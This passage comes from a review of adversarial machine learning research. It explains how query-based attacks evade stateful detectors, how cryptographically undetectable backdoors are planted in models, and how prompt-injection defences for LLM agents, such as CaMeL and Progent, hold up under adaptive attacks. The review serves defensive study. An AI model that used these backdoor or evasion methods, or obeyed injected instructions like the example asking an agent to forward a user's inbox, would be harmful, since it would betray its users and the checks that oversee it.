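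Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. They also want researchers to describe an attacker's knowledge more precisely. Some papers they examined give a "white-box" attacker the training data, while others explicitly withhold it.

Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence has gaps. Their phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed an attack that made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence. Victims may also fail to recognise or report an adversarial example. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

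An attacker without gradients may still achieve much the same result as one who has them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers could try random changes to a file and keep the best, though a gradient search would choose the changes more efficiently. A gradient attack can therefore stand in for a patient attacker who gets feedback from the detector.

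*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't normally query a network intrusion detector, so they get no feedback from it, and that the measured properties of network traffic constrain one another. It concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for these detectors.

### Counting the cost

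When an attacker has partial knowledge of a defence, a test can measure how much effort and money a successful attack takes. Researchers usually count queries, but this leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

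The simplest way to make query-based attacks harder is to limit the number of queries, but limits set for paying customers may be far too high to stop an attack. In 2019 Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries per minute. A defender can also look for suspicious patterns in the queries. Attackers who can't see a model's gradient often estimate it by submitting many slightly different versions of an image, which ordinary users have less reason to do.

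Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector around this difference. It stores each user's recent queries and uses a neural network E, called an encoder, to turn every image into a short list of numbers, with similar images close together. For a new query x, it computes the average distance to the k most similar earlier queries:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(x_j)\|_2$$

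With k = 50, a small average means the user has already sent many similar images, so the service closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. Real users who upload several photographs of the same scene might cause more false alarms.

They first ran standard attacks, then adapted them with "query blinding". The attacker disguises each query, for example by changing its brightness, hoping that the detector won't recognise it but the classifier will still give a useful answer. In the most effective version, a neural network learned to disguise the images.

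| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Following the boundary between labels | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation with learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Attack on a local substitute (any wrong label) | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The first two attacks triggered a detection about every 51 queries, almost as soon as the detector had the 50 earlier queries it needs. With the learned disguise, detections came about every 138 queries.

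Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of using a single account without being caught. Suppose the service stores the last 10,000 queries, and the attacker somehow knows when the next detection is due. The attacker can then clear the store before each detection by sending 10,000 unrelated images. Avoiding 97 detections takes about 970,000 queries, which would have cost roughly $1,500 at Google's prices, compared with $20 for the attack without the detector.

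The defence has limits that this price doesn't reflect. It can't detect an attack prepared entirely on another model, and it relies on keeping the encoder secret. Chen and colleagues recognised that every closed account reveals something about the encoder, but expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to exploit this.

### When refusals reveal the detector

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that attackers could learn what they needed with much less effort. They attacked four detectors of this kind, including Blacklight, which compares each query with those of all users, so opening new accounts doesn't help. Blacklight refuses similar queries instead of closing accounts, and had reduced the success rate of standard attacks to 0%.

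The attacker learns from each refusal that a query was too close to an earlier one. With the new method, the attacker first tries different spacings between queries to find out which ones the detector accepts. The attacker then continues at a suitable spacing and replaces any refused query with another random one. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in place, or whether there is one.

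The best of the six adapted attacks succeeded 99% of the time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, with an average of 1,540 queries. At least one of the six reached 99% on every combination of detector and dataset that Feng and colleagues tested. Others did much worse, and one succeeded only 38% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet. The additional queries cost between $1 and $18 at commercial prices.

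The detector by Chen and colleagues closes accounts, so Feng and colleagues ran newer attacks and switched accounts when necessary. One attack that follows the boundary between labels needed 21 accounts, compared with 288 detections for the 2019 attack. The two studies limited the changes to the image differently, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable. But an estimate of how many accounts an attacker needs holds only for the attacks available at the time. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a defence must also withstand attacks that don't exist yet.

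A defender could refuse queries that are less similar to each other, but that would block more legitimate users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically and derives upper bounds on the detection rate. Feng and colleagues changed the settings of existing detectors, and their attacks still had a high success rate.

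Newer detectors may make evasion harder again. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the method by Feng and colleagues still produced adversarial examples against its detector, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The detector's designers argue that any other way around it would need similar noise, but this is a prediction about attacks nobody has tried. The method adjusts to a detector's refusals, so this was more than a static test, but Feng and colleagues had designed it for earlier detectors.

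### Does publishing attacks help defenders?

The 2026 test was possible because Feng and colleagues had published their method. They presented it as a benchmark for future defences, and the new detector's designers used it as one. Apruzzese and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should release their code, because research moves quickly and reviewers miss mistakes that others can correct only if they can see the code. Code had been released for about half of the papers they examined.

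The main argument against publishing attack code is that criminals can reuse it, as they already do with phishing kits. Many researchers who attack language models keep their code private for this reason, so other designers have to run their tests with weaker attacks.

The evidence is one-sided because defenders report what they learn from published attacks, while criminals rarely do. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that attackers had adopted gradient methods after years of open publication, which suggests that publishing them had done limited harm up to 2022. This may not be true of language models, since anyone can copy a published jailbreak without understanding how it works.

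What researchers publish also matters. A fixed prompt may become less useful to attackers over time, because defenders can collect copies of it and train a detector to recognise them. A method that adapts to each new defence stays useful for longer, both to attackers and to anyone testing a defence properly. Publishing methods and results therefore seems easier to justify than publishing working prompts before developers have time to respond, although nobody appears to have measured the overall effect of either.

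### Matching the claim to the test

| Assumed attacker | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the defence | It stops the tested attacks in their current form |
| Knows the design but not the parameters | It resists the tested attacks, including those made on substitutes, while the parameters stay secret |
| Can only send queries, within a budget | The tested attacks cost more than that budget |
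| Behaves like attackers seen in practice | It is useful for now, if its benefits exceed its costs |
| Knows everything, but can make only limited changes | It may be secure within those limits, if the tester searched well |

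## Can a defence be built that attackers cannot adapt to?

Unlike a test, which can only try particular attacks, a proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has invented yet. In the two-by-two game, such a proof would rule out a third attack. Researchers have proved limits on what detectors can achieve and on what attackers can.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

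*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector robust up to distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust up to ε/2, without more training data. Robustly detecting altered images is therefore not much easier than robustly classifying them, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the original image showed.

The detector here is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The new classifier handles an incoming image x̂ in three steps:

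1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search for an image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. There is then always an image to find in step 2, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but

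$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the detector's guarantee also covers x′, and the label is correct.

A simple example with images as points on a line shows why the distance halves. Suppose the original is at 0 and ε = 8. If the attacker moves the image to 4, the search covers the points from 0 to 8, where every accepted image has the right label. If the attacker moves it to 6, a search wide enough to reach the original also extends to 12, and an accepted image at 9 may have the wrong label. Error-correcting codes show the same halving. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in the three copies but correct only one.

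The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, and no known fast method for neural networks is guaranteed to find an accepted image whenever one exists. The construction still helps to judge whether a claim is plausible. A detector said to be 90% robust at 8/255 per pixel implies a slow classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, whereas the best classifier on CIFAR-10 in 2021 reached about 79% without extra data.

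Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's published rates implied 75% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

The check assumes that a great deal of extra computation when classifying an image wouldn't by itself make a classifier much more robust. Nobody has proved this, but there is some evidence for it. Adversarially trained networks can already resist attacks on all of their CIFAR-10 training images but not on new ones, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a defence works. The detector in "The Odds are Odd" passed because its claimed results implied a classifier with 66% robust accuracy, below the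 79% of the best existing classifier, yet an adaptive attack had already evaded it on every image.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some studies measure the traces that particular backdoors leave, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors leave no trace that an efficient test could find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

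"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no algorithm with a reasonable running time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It proves that backdoors can be undetectable both to a defender who can only query the model and to one who can see everything in it.

When the defender can only query the model, the attacker uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The attacker adds a check that runs alongside the original classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before.

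Finding even one input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. This method works on any classifier and assumes only that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. However, someone who reads the model's parameters may notice the signature check.

For a defender who can also see the parameters and training data, the proof covers only two simple types of network with one hidden layer. In the first, each hidden unit computes

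$$\cos\left(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\right)$$

where g is a list of random numbers, and training adjusts only how the network combines these units. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. Adding the secret key to the input then shifts every g · x by roughly a whole number plus a half. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every unit changes sign, and so does the network's answer.

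Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones would be as hard as certain lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The second network uses ReLU hidden units instead, and its proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. That problem involves finding a hidden direction, defined by only a few of the variables, along which random data vary slightly more than usual.

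These backdoors use the same key for every input, so anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can learn the key by subtracting one from the other. The signature version avoids this weakness.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labels can't get this kind of protection. Such an attacker relies on the network learning during training which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as well. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

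Kaneko's results on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. But the argument assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which are often the hardest thing to get. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the parameters or tamper with the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions.

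### The same idea in modern networks

Networks with one hidden layer are far simpler than those in everyday use. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, adapted the ReLU construction to ResNet18 and a vision transformer. They start from the fact that any trained classifier already has internal directions that separate its classes, for example deer from horses. The attacker adds a linear layer just before the output, trains the network normally, and then strengthens the layer's weights along one of these directions, ν. The aim is to give the weights the covariance

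$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + \theta\,\nu\nu^{\top}$$

where σ² is the ordinary variance of the weights and θ the strength of the backdoor. The attacker then merges the extra layer into the output layer, so the architecture looks unchanged, and computes an image pattern that pushes the network's activity along ν.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that this change is practically impossible to detect, but have not proved it. The original proof requires random weights and a random secret direction. Training makes the weights non-random, and a defender could estimate ν. The conjecture also assumes that the defender can't train a clean network for comparison.

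They tested 16 pairs of classes from four image datasets, with ten runs each. The trigger worked between 85% and 100% of the time, but it often fooled the unmodified network too. When the goal was to make the vision transformer mistake cars for trucks, the trigger worked 91% of the time without the backdoor and 95% with it. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 9 percentage points on ResNet18 and 3 on the transformer.

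The defences were pruning, fine-tuning, a combination of the two, clipping large parameters, adding noise to the parameters, and two methods that try to reconstruct the trigger, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor for all 16 pairs. Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, but two of their ResNet18 results cast doubt on this:

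| | Clean network | Backdoored network | Backdoored network after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blood cells:** attack success | 49% | 90% | 54% |
| **Blood cells:** accuracy | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| **Tissue samples:** attack success | 27% | 88% | 35% |
| **Tissue samples:** accuracy | 93% | 87% | 84% |

In these two cases, clipping removed most of what the backdoor had added and lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points. It removed much less for most other pairs. The attack's designers ran all these tests themselves and did not include FT-SAM, the repair that had worked best against older backdoors.

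### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can stop a backdoor from working without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to do this. In one, the client knows exactly which training procedure to use and needs only computing power, so the provider can prove cryptographically that it followed the procedure. The client must also make sure that the random numbers used in training are genuine, because one of the backdoors can be planted by tampering with those numbers alone. This method doesn't help a client who relies on the provider's expertise to choose the procedure.

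Training the delivered model a little further may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent doesn't change it.

The defender can also smooth the model's answers by adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the results. If the trigger is much smaller than the noise, the average is almost the same with or without it, whatever the attacker has hidden in the model. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a trigger too large for the noise to mask, as long as nobody notices the change to the input.

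Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that for some tasks a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor's effect just by querying the model. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility, a property that lets the defender work out the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs.

A toy example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping round to 0 after 99, and the correct answer for x is 3x. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 40, and asks the model about 47 and 40. The correct answers are 41 and 20, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. Each query on its own is equally likely to be any number, so an attacker who chose 7 as a trigger has no control over what the model receives. If the model is wrong on only a few inputs, both answers are probably right.

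This works because of a property of the correct answers, not of the model, so the attacker can't interfere with it. But the task must have such a property, and photographs of animals have no obvious equivalent of adding 40.

### What a robustness certificate covers

Smoothing is also one way to obtain certified robustness, a proof that a classifier's answer can't change within a stated distance of a particular input:

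$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le r$$

The linear model from the first section shows how such a proof can work. It has 100,000 weights of size 0.01, so changing every pixel by at most ε can move the sum by at most 1,000ε. If an image's sum is 5 above the threshold, no change of up to 0.004 per pixel can alter the label, because the sum can fall by at most 4. With changes of up to 0.007, the sum could fall by 7, so the proof fails. For a deep network, the calculation has to bound the effect of many layers, and it often can't certify an image even when no attack on it exists.

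Within the distance r, the certificate holds however much the attacker knows and however well the attack is designed. It doesn't cover changes beyond that distance, such as a sticker on the object or a rotated picture. It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of images whose answer is both correct and certified.

This share can be low. Tramèr cites a 2020 classifier that reached 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, while the best adversarially trained classifier of 2021 resisted one standard gradient attack on about 79% of images. A better attack could lower the 79% figure but not the certified 39%. Both results are several years old, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than the current state of the art.

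A classifier certified against changes of up to 4/255 can also detect attacks of up to 8/255 if it rejects every image it can't certify. The point halfway between the original and the altered image is within 4/255 of both, so if both images are certified, their answers must agree. But this detector would answer correctly on only 39% of unaltered images. A 2021 detector with its own certificate reached 37% at 8/255, close to what Tramèr's reduction predicts.

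### Restricting what an agent can do

Text has no comparable distance, since a short sentence can change an agent's task completely. Some designers therefore accept that an attacker may mislead the language model, and limit what the agent can then do. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve other defences but did not include these.

A well-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other outside text. Ordinary software runs the program, records where every piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this record against fixed rules before each tool call.

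Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Anna. The program reads the notes, summarises them and emails the summary to the address listed for Anna in the user's contacts. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. If the program had to take Anna's address from the notes, the software would have a record that the address came from an untrusted source and could block the message or ask the user.

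The strongest published results come from CaMeL's designers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use it.

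The guarantee covers actions, not the text that the user reads, so false statements in the notes could still end up in Anna's summary. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a private value is above 100, anyone who sees the error learns that the value is above 100. The CaMeL paper demonstrates one leak through errors and another through indirect dependencies between data.

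### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues point out that most headline results for such defences come from fixed sets of attacks. They ran an adaptive test on Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can relax them as the task proceeds. The attack targets this model by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that the user has already approved.

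The test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, combined with every injection goal for that setting. These are averages over three runs:

| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banking:** attack success | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| **Slack:** attack success | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| **Workspace:** attack success | 0% | 0% | 0% |
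| **All three:** attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| **All three:** tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed only about three fifths as many tasks and made roughly 15 times as many model calls. The workspace results don't show whether Progent stops attacks, because the attacks there failed even without a defence.

Overall, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, which Gilmer and colleagues would treat as a sign of an incomplete test. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They used a single handwritten template without optimising it, and they did not try to misuse tools that the rules already permitted. If a task allows payments, for example, an attacker might only need to change who receives the money.

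Progent's designers had reported similar success rates for their own adaptive attacks, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, using GPT-4o. The new test was independent of them, but the researchers who ran it work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

### A proof for actions and a measurement for text

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, separates what a design can prove from what it can only measure. Each input gets a trust rank based on where it came from. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. When several inputs jointly control a decision, it gets the lowest of their ranks:

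$$\text{rank} = \min(\text{rank}_1, \text{rank}_2, \dots)$$

Ordinary code permits an action only if this rank reaches a fixed threshold. If the four sources rank from 4 down to 1 and an action needs a rank of at least 3, the code blocks any action that a web page influenced, however convincing the page was.

Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 input configurations up to a certain size and found that none let an untrusted source authorise an action or change the operator's task. A further argument extends this result to inputs of any size. The proof assumes that the system has labelled each source correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code that enforces the rules.

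The design has no such guarantee for the text of the answer. The language model first rewrites less trusted material as plain statements, to remove any instructions, and then answers using labelled blocks. With Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of fixed injections that failed from 27% to 94%. In adaptive tests, a different model wrote attacks for 30 scenarios. The defence held in 87% of them (95% interval 70% to 95%), both when the attacker had inside knowledge of the defence and when it did not. None of the 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action succeeded.

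These tests were small, and Shkolnikov ran them on his own design. The attacker had a search budget of only 10, while Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries. The quality of ordinary answers fell from 77% to 73%, but on 30 tasks that is a difference of one task. The tasks all asked for text, so they don't show how often the rules would block an action the user wanted.

Such rules could make an agent much less useful for tasks in which outside text has to influence an action. A user might ask an agent to read incoming email and add any meetings to a calendar. If the rules never let an email affect the calendar, the agent can't do the job. If they allow it, an attacker can send a fake invitation. CaMeL and some similar designs can ask the user to approve such actions, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may stop reading them carefully.
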